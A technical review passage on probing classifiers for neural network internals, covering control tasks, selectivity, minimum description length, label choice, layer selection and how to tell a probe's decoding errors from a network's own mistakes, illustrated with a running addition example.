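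Selectivity made the most difference in the comparison between layers. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate, as several earlier papers had found, but probes on the second layer were more selective, by 5.4 points for the linear probe. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, so probes there may rely more on that identity. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy may not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

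The untrained version supports their caution about accuracy. Its context layers had learned nothing about grammar, yet the larger probe was 97.1% accurate on it, slightly better than on ELMo's trained second layer. The probe's errors, roughly 3% of its readings, can't reflect mistakes in grammatical processing learned from context, because the network had learned none. The random tags distinguish the two versions better than accuracy does, since the same probe learned 95.5% of those tags from the untrained layers and 88.2% from the trained ones.

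Hewitt and Liang also trained ten probes of each kind and compared their mistakes. The larger probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment". But in names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", they often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, when the annotators had tagged it as singular. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the larger probes found two separate signs in the activation, one that the word was part of a name and one that it looked plural, and combined them into a tag. If so, the probes introduced the mistake, and ELMo had not confused the two tags.

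They present this only as a hypothesis and did not test it. We would need evidence about how ELMo's later computation processes "Systems" to decide whether the larger probes misread the word or the linear probes missed a confusion in ELMo itself.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues think the worry about probes "learning the task" is confused, because if a probe can learn to predict tags from activations, the activations must contain the information. They think the best way to measure how much information the activations contain is to use the most accurate probe available, however complicated. As in Harding's test for information, a probe gives only a lower bound, H(Z) − L(g), and a lower loss brings this bound closer to the true amount. A weaker probe therefore gives a worse estimate, with no compensating advantage.

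They also object to the control task itself. The best solution to it is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words. Preferring selective probes therefore means preferring probes that are bad at memorising, although memory is a large part of knowing a language, since people have to learn words one at a time. As for "Systems", they point out that the larger probes made fewer mistakes overall, so they think a researcher who uses the linear probe will misinterpret the activations more often.

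As a baseline, "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposes a control function, which changes the activation instead of the labels. In the paper's experiments, the function replaced BERT's activation for a word with a vector that depends only on the word and not on its sentence. The difference in information between the two vectors is what BERT adds by processing context. The experiments covered eleven languages, and each estimate used the best of 50 trained probes.

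In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. Probes reduced this to 0.23 bits with BERT's activations and to 0.39 with fastText, whose word vectors ignore context. In Turkish, BERT did worse, at 0.36 bits against 0.23 for fastText, and it came out ahead in only five of the eleven languages. In theory BERT can't do worse, because an activation that identifies the word must contain at least as much information as the word alone. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes could not learn everything from a limited training set. The probes' shortfall was thus larger than the difference they were meant to measure, even though the researchers had looked for the strongest probes they could find.

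Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between the activation and the probe. They rewrite the loss as

L(g) = H(Z) − I(Z; h) + gap

where the gap is the family gap and the training gap together. A loss can be low because the activation contains a lot of information or because the probe has a small gap, and these are the two possibilities that Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate. They also argue that the control task and the control function are nearly equivalent, since in both cases the error is a difference between two gaps that nobody can compute.

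One reason to doubt this equivalence is that the proof assumes the random labels are independent of the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's task, however, the word fixes the random label, so an activation that identifies the word also determines the label. If it determines the real tag too, the remaining uncertainty is zero for both tasks, and the difference between the two losses is the control task's gap minus the real task's gap. That difference would measure how much harder the random labels are for this kind of probe to learn, and would not estimate the information in the activation.

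The experiments are also less convincing than Zhu and Rudzicz's description of them. They tried over 10,000 probe settings on three languages and report that the two criteria agree highly, but the rank correlations between the criteria were only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. They argue that the choice of control matters no more than the choice of score, because measuring the same control by accuracy and by loss gives correlations of 0.06 to 0.18. The comparison is fair, but it also suggests that researchers who use different scores may end up with different probes.

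Pimentel and colleagues are right about the amount of information, but their advice is bad for finding a network's errors. A probe that approaches their ideal will read 6, the correct hundreds digit, from any activation that identifies 347 + 258, even if the network then prints 505. But weakening the probe does not by itself bring its readings closer to the operative value, and may only add decoding errors.

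They conceded that simple probes may be useful for revealing whether information is structured so that later parts of the system can easily use it. They called this "ease of extraction", knew of no good way to measure it, and suggested that future work concentrate on it.

### Counting the cost of the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one such measure. In their example, Alice has the activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can train a probe and send only what Bob needs to correct its predictions, but Bob doesn't have the probe, so she must send that too. The total number of bits is the description length. A complicated probe can predict the labels well and still give a long description length, because the probe itself takes many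 bits to describe.

Voita and Titov compute this total in two ways. One explicitly adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The other, called online coding, never sends the probe. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and she and Bob each train the same probe on them. She uses this probe to compress the next portion, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is small if the probe learns the task from a few examples, because most of the labels then take few bits to send.

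They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's word vectors, before ELMo processes context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 267 kilobits to send, compared with 163 for the real ones, by the method that explicitly counts the bits needed for the probe's weights. The probe needed a much larger set of rules to learn the random tags.

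The method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. For ELMo's first context layer, it kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang found a suitable size by trying several and comparing selectivity, whereas this method sets the size during training.

Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on the word vectors. In eight of them, accuracy was no higher on the real task than on the control task, but description length was shorter for the real task in all ten. Changing only the random starting point of training could change which of ELMo's context layers had the higher accuracy, but their order by description length stayed the same.

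Ranking the layers by description length gives a different order from ranking them by selectivity. The real tags took 85 kilobits to encode with the first context layer and 103 with the second, so the first layer is better by this measure, as it was by accuracy. The second layer has higher selectivity because random tags are harder to learn there, but the description length of the real tags doesn't depend on the random ones. Neither result can establish which layer ELMo relies on for parts of speech.

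Belinkov points out that description length still depends on the choice of probe and data. He also mentions some support for the measure. Lovering and colleagues found that models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when it was easier to extract by this measure. If that holds more widely, a short description is some evidence that the network uses the property, though the finding is a correlation across cases.

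Codelength is less helpful for a single input. The total is a sum over labels, so we can calculate how many bits each label needs. The correct hundreds digit of 347 + 258 is 6. If the probe gives it a probability of 0.05, encoding that label takes 4.3 bits, against 3.3 bits for guessing among ten equally likely digits. The higher number suggests that this sum is an exception to the pattern the probe has learned. But the number is the same whether the network represented a 6 that the probe misread or a 5 that the probe read correctly.

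### When the control depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang designed the control task so that only the probe could learn it. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where this reasoning fails. Using the 12-layer version of the language model GPT-2, they compared ordinary probes, which are trained on stored activations, with a prompting method. For the prompting method, they trained a short sequence of vectors to place before the input, so that GPT-2 itself would produce the tag as its next token.

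On the trained GPT-2, prompting was 94.3% accurate on real tags and 74.5% on random ones, a selectivity of 19.8. A linear probe was 89.6% accurate on real tags and 48.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 40.8. By this measure, prompting is much worse than the linear probe at keeping the probe's own learning out of the result.

They then repeated both tests on GPT-2 with random weights, which contained no learned knowledge. Prompting reached 13.1% on the real tags, barely better than always guessing the most common tag. The linear probe still reached 38.8%, so by this measure prompting learns less by itself than the probe does.

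The contradiction arises because accuracy on the random tags depends on the network as well as the probe. When Li, Cotterell and Sachan replaced the trained GPT-2 with the random one, accuracy on the random tags fell from 74.5% to 7.7% for prompting and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with a hidden layer. If only the probe's capacity mattered, both accuracies should have stayed about the same.

Hewitt and Liang have a good reply, because their own results already showed this effect. The same linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags from ELMo's first layer and 65.2% from the second, and they explained the difference by how easily the probe could identify words. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on both their skill and their materials. So the finding does not refute selectivity, but it does show that a probe's selectivity is not fixed and cannot be assumed to carry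 over from one network to another.

The untrained baseline isn't a neutral standard either, because random weights made words easier to identify in ELMo and harder in GPT-2. A probe may do badly on an untrained network because the probe can't learn the task by itself, or because the random layers have made the words harder to identify. Li, Cotterell and Sachan also warn that prompting has learned parameters of its own and can at least pick up the most common label. Prompting adds vectors that change how GPT-2 processes the sentence, so a wrong tag may not reflect the value GPT-2 would have used without them.

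Another control is to train the network on data that makes the property useless for its task. Belinkov describes how he, Ravichander and Hovy did this by giving the property the same value in every training example. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. Above-chance accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the network represents the property.

### Position and surface text

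Belinkov notes that random labels suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to apply them more broadly. If every sum gets its own random digit, for example, no probe can predict the digits of new sums, so the control is useless. The labels have to depend on something that recurs, such as the pair of leading digits, so that all sums of the form 3__ + 2__ share a random digit. A probe that learned these labels would be able to find both leading digits and look up a result, which is most of what it needs to do the addition itself.

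In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) chose position as the recurring property. They copied single activations from a language model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer, into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise. They trained linear probes to predict this label from the activation, on 25 tasks and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

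Activations from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do fairly well by working out how far along the chain an activation came from, without reading anything about whether it would help. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this:

- **Origin control:** every activation at a given position gets the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recovering the position.
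- **Within-position control:** the real labels are shuffled among activations at the same position, so a probe can succeed only by learning how often each position recovers the answer.

Each probe's score was the probability that it ranked a recovering activation above a failed one, so guessing would score 0.5. Llama's probes averaged 0.84 on the real labels, 0.62 on the origin control and 0.55 on the within-position control. Qwen's averaged 0.80, 0.60 and 0.53. Position alone explains little of the probes' success. The one clear exception was a task about judging causes, where Qwen's probe scored 0.52, slightly below its origin control.

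Unlike the usual labels, these record what happened when the model ran with the activation. If a probe predicts "recovering" but the run failed, the model did not use the activation as the probe predicted, so the error is in the probe. But the labels show only whether an activation leads to the right answer in a different run, not the value of any intermediate quantity in the original chain.

A probe may also succeed because of differences in the text itself. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model saw a set of test questions during training. Researchers train such a probe to separate those questions from ones the model has not seen. If one set is newer, its topics and wording may differ, and the probe can use these differences to separate the sets without detecting any memory of the questions. Braun cites work by Das and colleagues showing that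 classifiers with no access to the model can separate the two groups well on several popular test sets.

Braun therefore requires two controls. One repeats the procedure with random labels, as Hewitt and Liang did. The other is the strongest classifier possible without activations from the model's later layers. It uses short character sequences, length, punctuation, the model's initial word vectors, and the text's probability under a separate model. The probe's excess separability is the amount by which it outperforms this classifier.

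Braun found that subtracting the classifier's accuracy can fail badly. In simulations where the model had no memory of either set, the test should have raised a false alarm about 5% of the time. It did so 3% of the time when the surface classifier had 96 features, but 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The larger classifier had more features to fit with the same number of examples, so it was less accurate (57% instead of 65%), which made the probe look better by comparison.

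The surface classifier also has a training gap, so a badly trained control can make an ordinary probe look impressive. Selectivity has the same problem because it is also a difference between two accuracies. A random-label task that is hard to learn for an irrelevant reason will raise a probe's selectivity without making its readings more faithful.

Braun instead compared how the probe's accuracy changed from layer to layer, which cancels the surface classifier's overall accuracy. The surface signal can also change with depth, so he corrected for that change using an estimate from questions the model had not seen. On real models, this correction varied more than the chance variation he was testing against. When he accounted for the correction's variation, one result went from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745, and he no longer counted it as evidence that the model had seen the questions.

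### What selectivity says about one wrong reading

Suppose a highly selective probe reads 5 for the hundreds digit of 347 + 258, which is actually 6. Because the probe is selective, it is less likely to have produced its readings by recognising inputs and recalling their labels. This makes the readings that match the right answer more informative about the network, but it does little to explain the wrong one. The probe may have been too simple to decode a 6 that was in the activation, or the activation may have contained a 5 that the probe read correctly.

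Raising a probe's selectivity can make it harder to tell the probe's decoding errors from the network's misrepresentations. In a second task, Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer was 92.3% accurate, with a selectivity of −0.7. When they penalized large weights more strongly to make the probe more selective, selectivity rose to 6.2 and accuracy fell to 90.5%. Some of the additional false readings may be decoding errors by a probe that had become too weak, and others may be misrepresentations that the stronger probe had hidden by working out the right answer, but selectivity doesn't measure how many there are of each.

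Low selectivity is also hard to interpret. It shows that the probe can memorise, which is a reason to distrust its true readings, but the probe may still have read the network's value on this input.

A better choice of random labels could not remove this limit. Two networks could be identical up to the layer under study, and so produce the same activation for every sum, but differ in their later layers. For 347 + 258, the first might act on a hundreds digit of 6 and the second on a 5. A probe trained on either network gets the same activations and the same labels, real or random, so its selectivity is the same for both. If the probe reads 5, that is a decoding error in the first network and a correct reading of a misrepresentation in the second.

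## Changing the probe's form, training labels and layer

A researcher who distrusts a probe's output can train a different probe on the same stored activations. Suppose one probe decodes the hundreds digit of 347 + 258 as 5 and another decodes it as 6, which is correct. Both probes used the same activation, so the first probe's 5 is not good evidence that the network had the digit wrong.

The 6 isn't good evidence that the network represented the sum correctly, either. If the labels are the true sums, training rewards the probe for outputting 6, whether or not the network represents a 6. The probe may have decoded a 6 that the other probe missed. But it may also have added the numbers itself, or learned to recognise the sums that the network gets wrong and correct them, while the later layers still use a 5.

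Agreement between probes has a similar weakness. If ten probes all read 5, the network may represent 5, or the probes may share a fault, such as training data in which few sums require carrying. How much a comparison shows therefore depends on what changed between the probes.

### Four probes for one digit

Sun and colleagues varied both the form and the labels of their probes on Gemma 2 2B. Their rounding probe failed to predict the digit that the network was about to print, while the other three reached about 92%. One of these, the circular probe, has two weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, and turns an activation into an angle:

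θ = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h), digit = 10θ / 2π

The labels were the network's own answers, so the better probes could not have improved on the rounding probe by correcting the network's mistakes. The rounding probe failed because of its form. Extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement, because the circular probe has only a few thousand weights and did about as well as a multilayer probe with more than a million.

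Sun and colleagues then kept the same sums and activations but changed the labels to the true digits. Accuracy again passed 90%. The network's digit was wrong on about half of these sums, so the two sets of labels differed there, yet probes could learn either set from the same activations. Where the two probes' readings differ, only one can match the operative value. Just before the network prints its answer, the probe trained on the network's answers is a much better guide to that value. Therefore, on most of the sums the network got wrong, the probe trained on the true digits misreads the network even though it gives the correct digit for the sum.

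Sun and colleagues found that probes at layer 5 could read the digits of both numbers but not their sum, which suggests that that probe didn't find the right digit simply by adding the numbers.

This assumes that a probe could have learned to add at layer 5, but it had little data to learn from. Of the 800 sums, 560 were used for training and 240 for testing. With totals below 1,000, the two hundreds digits can form 36 pairs, and in 28 of them the answer also depends on a carry. That makes 64 cases, with fewer than nine training sums each on average, and the probe must also work out the carry from the other digits. Learning to read one digit from 560 examples is far easier. The probe may have failed at layer 5 for lack of data, even with every digit available.

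Deeper layers may also contain partial results, such as the carry or the total of the two hundreds digits. A probe could finish the sum from these even if it couldn't do the whole addition at layer 5. The check is therefore evidence against the probe doing the whole addition from the digits, but the probe could still be completing a nearly finished sum. Sun and colleagues interpret the probes as refining partial and noisy information about the result, which is consistent with this possibility.

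A more direct test would train the same probe on the same 560 sums, with a clean list of the six digits in place of the activation. If the probe learned to add from that list, its failure at layer 5 would be more informative. One could also train the probe on more sums. Sun and colleagues ran the model on 319,972 sums and it got only 3,329 wrong, but the probe doesn't need examples of the model's errors to learn to add.

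The rounding probe provides some evidence for their side. If the activations encoded the two numbers as plain magnitudes, the probe could use a weighted sum to add them, divide by 100 and subtract a half, then round the result to get the hundreds digit. For a total of 605, this gives 5.55, which rounds to 6. The probe failed at every layer, so at least the simplest way for a probe to do the addition seems not to have worked.

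The operand check does less to rule out that the probe learned to correct the network's errors. The network got about half of the sums wrong, so the probe trained on the truth had roughly 280 training examples that paired a wrong internal digit with the right label. Sun and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the network's digit would be correct, and most of these passed 90% accuracy in the later layers. The activation therefore contains both the network's digit and signs that it is wrong, and a probe could combine them. Those signs are hardly readable in the early layers, so a probe that corrects the network would fail at layer 5, as the probes did.

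Another of their experiments fits this explanation but doesn't rule out the alternative. They applied probes trained on bare sums to word problems that the model solved in ordinary prose. The logistic probe, which keeps a separate total for each digit, was 87% accurate on the model's digit and 64% on the true one. The multilayer probe scored 85% and 69%. A correction learned on bare sums might well carry over worse than a reading of the digit that the model is about to write. But the same gap would appear if the right answer were present but encoded more weakly.

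### A network that swaps two values

In the clearest case of a probe correcting a network, the probe doesn't need to do any arithmetic. For example, a hypothetical network might add perfectly except that it always swaps 5 and 6 in the hundreds place. The counts below are invented.

| True digit | Digit the network acts on and prints | Probe trained on the truth | Probe trained on the network's answers | Sums |
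|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 100 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 120 |
| Any other | Same as the true digit | True digit | True digit | 780 |

The probe trained on the truth is 100% accurate, although the network is wrong on 220 sums. The probe has learned to label the network's 5 as 6 and its 6 as 5. If both probes in the table are logistic, they could have the same ten weight vectors, with those for 5 and 6 swapped. They are equally simple and fit their own labels equally well, so neither limiting the probe's capacity nor measuring its selectivity can expose this relabeling.

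More generally, suppose the operative value is u = π(z), where π gives every true value a different output. A probe trained on the truth can undo π and recover z every time. If the network instead acted on a 5 whenever the true digit was 5 or 6, the operative value would no longer determine the true digit. A probe that had only this value could be right on at most 120 of the 220 sums, and the rest would be false readings.

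A probe must compute more to correct less regular errors. If a network drops the carry only when the tens column sums to exactly ten, the probe must read the network's digit and also detect that condition. It could learn to do so with enough training examples.

One remedy is to train the probe only on sums that the network gets right, so that it has no errors to learn corrections from, and then apply it to sums that the network gets wrong. In the swapping network, the training data would also contain no sums with a 5 or a 6 in the hundreds place, and a researcher would notice the gap. This remedy doesn't stop a probe from doing the addition itself.

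Whether the network's internal value counts as a 5 depends on how the later layers use it. If they swapped the two digits back before printing, the network would make no mistakes, and the probe trained on the truth would be reading the value correctly.

### When the labels name the wrong property

In a well-known case, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board. Linear probes trained to identify pieces as black or white did badly, so decoding the board seemed to require nonlinear probes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then labelled each piece by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by colour. Linear probes succeeded with these labels, which showed that the earlier failure came from the choice of labels.

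A little algebra explains the difference. Let s be +1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the piece is then

c = s × t

with +1 for black. If the activation contains s and t as separate directions, a linear probe can weigh and add them but can't multiply them. There are four combinations of s and t, and no weighted sum with a cut-off gets the colour right in more than three. That would be 75% accuracy if the four were equally common, which is the top of the 62–75% range that linear probes reached. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication.

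The new labels describe the same pieces as the old ones, given whose turn it is, and they did not make the probe more powerful. The jump in accuracy is therefore unlikely to come from the probe learning to correct the network's errors.

A colour probe trained only on positions where black is about to move would read most pieces as the opposite colour on white's turns, even if the network made no mistake. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which a probe for shape is trained on red objects and applied to blue ones. The result depends on the alignment, α, between the directions that separate the shapes in the two colours. At α = 1 the probe transfers, at α = 0 its direction is at right angles to the correct one, and below zero it points the wrong way. For the Othello probe, α would be close to −1.

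Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer Sudoku network that filled 98.4% of cells correctly. Linear probes for the digit in each cell never exceeded about 80% accuracy. Changing the labels to whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or box revealed a property that probes decoded perfectly in the middle layers. Probes for which digits could still go in an empty cell were also perfect. The same facts determine those digits, since a digit can go in a cell only if its row, column and box all lack it.

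A researcher who treated the cell probes' false readings as the network's mistakes would have been wrong, since the network is nearly always right. But the better labels don't show that the cell probes misread anything. In Othello, the relabelled board and whose turn it is determine each piece's colour. In Sudoku, knowing which digits each row, column and box contains doesn't generally determine where they are, though the network can also use the earlier moves that placed them. At the position that the probes read, the network may not represent the contents of every cell in a form it uses, in which case many of the false readings occur because there is no such representation to decode.

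### Two training designs, opposite orders

Labels matter even more when nobody can check the property directly. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems by two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They restarted the model from many points along each solution and counted how often it reached the right answer. Some solutions were recoverable up to a certain step, but restarts from that step on almost never succeeded. In others, which they call near misses, restarts from the last point they tested still succeeded more than 10% of the time.

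Two probes were trained on the same activations, from layers 23 and 24. The confidence probe was trained to predict whether the final answer would be correct. The combined probe had the same target for correct solutions, but for wrong ones its target was the success rate of the restarts.

The two probes tended to rank the failures in opposite orders. In the 8B model, the probability that a randomly chosen derailed solution scored higher than a randomly chosen near miss was 0.76 with the confidence probe and 0.40 with the combined probe. In the 4B model, the probabilities were 0.67 and 0.36. A probability of 0.5 would mean that a probe ranked neither kind of failure higher overall.

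In the 8B model, the confidence probe gave 81% of the derailed solutions at least an even chance of being correct, compared with 47% of the near misses. This difference doesn't establish that the model itself is more overconfident when its reasoning derails, because the activations also support the opposite order, which the combined probe gives. Neither probe's score can be taken as the model's own estimate without further evidence.

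Subhnil and colleagues caution against concluding that the labels reversed the order. The confidence probe could use only earlier steps of a solution, while the combined probe could use all of them. The probes also weighted the steps differently, were trained on different schedules, and were each scored on their own held-out solutions. Subhnil and colleagues did not train the confidence probe's design on the combined probe's labels, which would have helped to isolate the effect of the labels.

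They suspect that the combined probe's ranking comes from its training target. By definition, a near miss, unlike a derailed solution, still has a fair success rate at the last point tested, so a probe trained to fit those rates learns to rank near misses higher. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the ranking even less informative about what the model itself represents.

The labels can also be wrong. Subhnil and colleagues collected restarts a second time for the 4B model, with fewer restarts per point. Of the 815 derailed solutions in both collections, 84 were classified differently in the two. A probe that disagrees with such a label may still be decoding the network correctly.

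### Choosing a layer

Researchers usually choose a layer by training a separate probe at each layer and comparing their accuracies. If they pick the best layer using the test data and report its score on the same data, the score will tend to be too high.

Suppose probes at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B had a true accuracy of 90%. On 240 test sums, chance would typically shift each score by about 2 points. If these shifts were independent, we would expect the best layer to score nearly 94%. In practice the best score is usually inflated by less, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes are tested on the same sums.

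Cross-validation can avoid this problem. The researcher divides the data into several parts, called folds, and tests on each in turn, using only the other folds to choose the layer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) follows this procedure on 444 programming tasks, with 50 splits of the data. The procedure selected layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, and other layers in the rest, so it would have been too precise to claim that the information sits at layer 30 in particular.

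The size of the bias varies a lot. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), choosing the layer on held-out folds lowered the average score by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a bias of at most 0.010. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), stricter cross-validation lowered one model's score by 0.005 and raised another's by 0.026.

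The bias was much larger for networks trained on recordings of brain activity. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that choosing the layer on separate validation data instead of the test data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, this change eliminated a middle layer's apparent advantage over the output. In one of these, a lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. The largest advantage that remained was 0.202, but scores varied across layers in the same way in an untrained copy of that network, so training had not produced the advantage.

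Even when the test data aren't used to choose the layer, a leaky split can still distort the results. When Subhnil and colleagues split their data by solution instead of by problem, 97.6% of the validation solutions shared a problem with a training solution. With that split, the confidence probe's miss rates for derailed solutions and near misses in the 4B model differed by 0.085 after controls, compared with 0.037 when the data were split by problem.

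An unbiased method of choosing a layer may still pick the wrong one for studying errors. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) picks the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated score on the training data, which keeps the evaluation fair. But that score measures agreement with the labels. If the labels are true values, the score favours layers where a probe can best work out the truth, including by correcting the network's errors, so the layer where the network has settled on a wrong value could score lower. Choosing the layer by how well a probe predicts the network's own answer avoids this particular problem.

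### Moving a probe between layers

In a sweep, researchers train a new probe at every layer. Sometimes they instead apply one probe at several layers to see whether those layers represent a property in the same way. False readings at a layer the probe wasn't trained on are weak evidence of a network error, because the network may still represent the value correctly there in a different form.

In the Sudoku network, Kniazev and Fijalkow's probes trained on layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, while those trained on layers 4 to 7 were almost perfect throughout the middle layers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a similar division in a much deeper network, where probes transferred well among the later layers but poorly between early and late layers.

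Retraining a probe helps to show whether information has been lost or has only changed form. If a new probe succeeds where the moved one failed, the information is still there. If the new probe also fails, the information may be gone or may need a different kind of probe. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applies this reasoning to a network that continued to train after researchers had fitted a probe to it. A linear mapping with an offset, fitted without labels, restored the old probe's accuracy in all nine cases. Ravulapalli and Chadha likewise found that a probe fitted before further training lost more accuracy than probes refitted during it.

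In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) report the most extreme probe failure. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model missed all 4,957 contradictions in a set of 16,384 questions. For example, it accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. They then trained a probe on early layers to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and the probe was wrong 86% of the time when they applied it to late layers.

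Reversing every reading would have made the probe about 86% accurate, so the late layers still contained the information. Yuan and Vlachos suggest that in the late layers, the activations for contradictions move so close to those for valid conclusions that the probe confuses them. They also consider other explanations, including a general shift in the activations and their compression into fewer dimensions. Their main suggestion seems incomplete. The model failed about 30% of the questions, so if the probe's data had the same mix, misreading every failure would produce an error rate of only about 30%. To reach an 86% error rate, the probe must also have misread most of the successes.

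A probe can also fail after a smaller change. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained probes on the Sudoku network at the point where it had read the starting digits, then applied them to later moves at the same layer. The share of completely correct readings fell towards zero as the grid filled up, but the probes' scores still ranked present digits above absent ones almost perfectly. The cut-off between yes and no had come from much emptier grids. The false readings were decoding errors that a new cut-off would have fixed.

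### Position and the coming answer

A probe also has to read the right token position. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small networks on three-digit sums with the digits written units first. The networks that produced one digit at a time were almost always right. Yet at the equals sign, linear probes could read the units digit of the answer but did little better than chance on the tens and hundreds at every layer. Networks that had to produce the whole number at once contained all three digits at that position by the last layer.

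On a network that adds perfectly, a probe for the hundreds digit at the equals sign would therefore be wrong most of the time, probably because the network hasn't computed that digit yet. Gemma 2 2B writes the hundreds digit first, so the equals sign was a sensible place for Sun and colleagues to look.

Recorded positions can be wrong too. For about half of their solutions, Subhnil and colleagues found that the activation stored for the final step came from an earlier step. They did not rescore their results with corrected positions.

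Trying every layer at every position takes a lot of compute. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose the layer and position without labels. They estimate how changes in an activation affect the network's final layer on average, and use this to convert the activation into probabilities for words. An activation is "loud" for a property if the total probability of words about that property is high. They tested the method on two language models navigating small grids, with probes that predicted the next move.

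The loudest layer was a good choice but not always the best. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe scored 0.800 at the loudest layer (layer 15) and 0.818 at layer 17 (chance is 0.25). Accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20, so picking the middle layer would have worked about as well. Position mattered more than layer. In the same model, accuracy was 0.12 to 0.16 higher at loud positions than at random ones at every layer. Probes trained at the ends of sentences also did badly elsewhere. At random positions, a multilayer probe trained at sentence ends scored 0.445, while one trained at random positions scored 0.584, so much of the sentence-end probe's error there came from where it was trained.

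When a model is about to choose a move, words about that move are likely to be strongly represented in its activations. A probe placed shortly before the answer could therefore succeed by predicting the answer instead of detecting the intended property. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) shows that linear probes can predict words that a model has not yet written. Their accuracy falls with distance, and eight tokens ahead it is about the same as guessing from word frequencies.

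A probe that reads the model's coming answer does little harm for the hundreds digit, because the coming digit is a close guide to the operative value. The problem matters more for a judgement such as whether a statement is true. A model may have judged the statement correctly and still be about to give the wrong answer, and the probe would then make it look as if the model had misjudged the statement. Yuan and Vlachos raise the same concern about their own probes, which may detect the answer the model has settled on and not its reasoning. For Llama, it seems at least as likely that the probes detect a difference between kinds of question, because the model gave almost the same answer to every question.

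Dimofte and colleagues trained their main probes on the model's own choices. They cut its reasoning short at each position, made it answer immediately and used that answer as the label. To check that loudness didn't just reflect what the model was about to say, they trained other probes to predict whether the goal was to the left or right of the agent, a label they could read from the grid. These probes were also more accurate at louder positions. In GPT-OSS-20B, the linear ones trained at loud positions had an accuracy of 0.60 on the quietest tenth of positions and 0.91 on the loudest tenth.

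But an agent whose goal lies to the left will often move left, so these probes could still be decoding the planned move, as Dimofte and colleagues acknowledge. A sharper test would use positions where a wall forces the agent to move away from its goal. If the probe then places the goal in the direction of the move, it is probably decoding the planned move, and its error is little evidence of whether the model represents the goal's location correctly.

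## Comparing the probe's reading with the network's answers

Retraining a probe shows which values a researcher can extract from an activation, but not which of them the network uses. The network's answers are better evidence of which values it uses, because the later layers produce those answers.

### Answers that follow from a false reading

Suppose a probe on a middle layer reads 5 as the hundreds digit of 347 + 258, which is 605. If the network then prints 505, its answer matches the probe's reading, which suggests that the network misrepresented the digit. If it prints 605, the probe more likely misread a correct value. If it prints 705, the answer is also wrong, but the 5 that the probe read wouldn't explain it. A match on the same wrong digit is therefore much better evidence of misrepresentation than the fact that the probe and the network were both wrong.

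How much a match shows depends on the ratio

P(prints 5 | u = 5) / P(prints 5 | u = 6)

where u is the operative value at the probe's layer. Suppose that when u is 5, the network prints a 5 in the hundreds place 95% of the time. If the later layers turn a 6 into a 5 on only 1% of sums, the ratio is 95, and a printed 5 is strong evidence that the middle layer already had the digit wrong. But 347 + 258 has a borderline carry. If the later layers lose the carry on half of such sums, the ratio is only 1.9.

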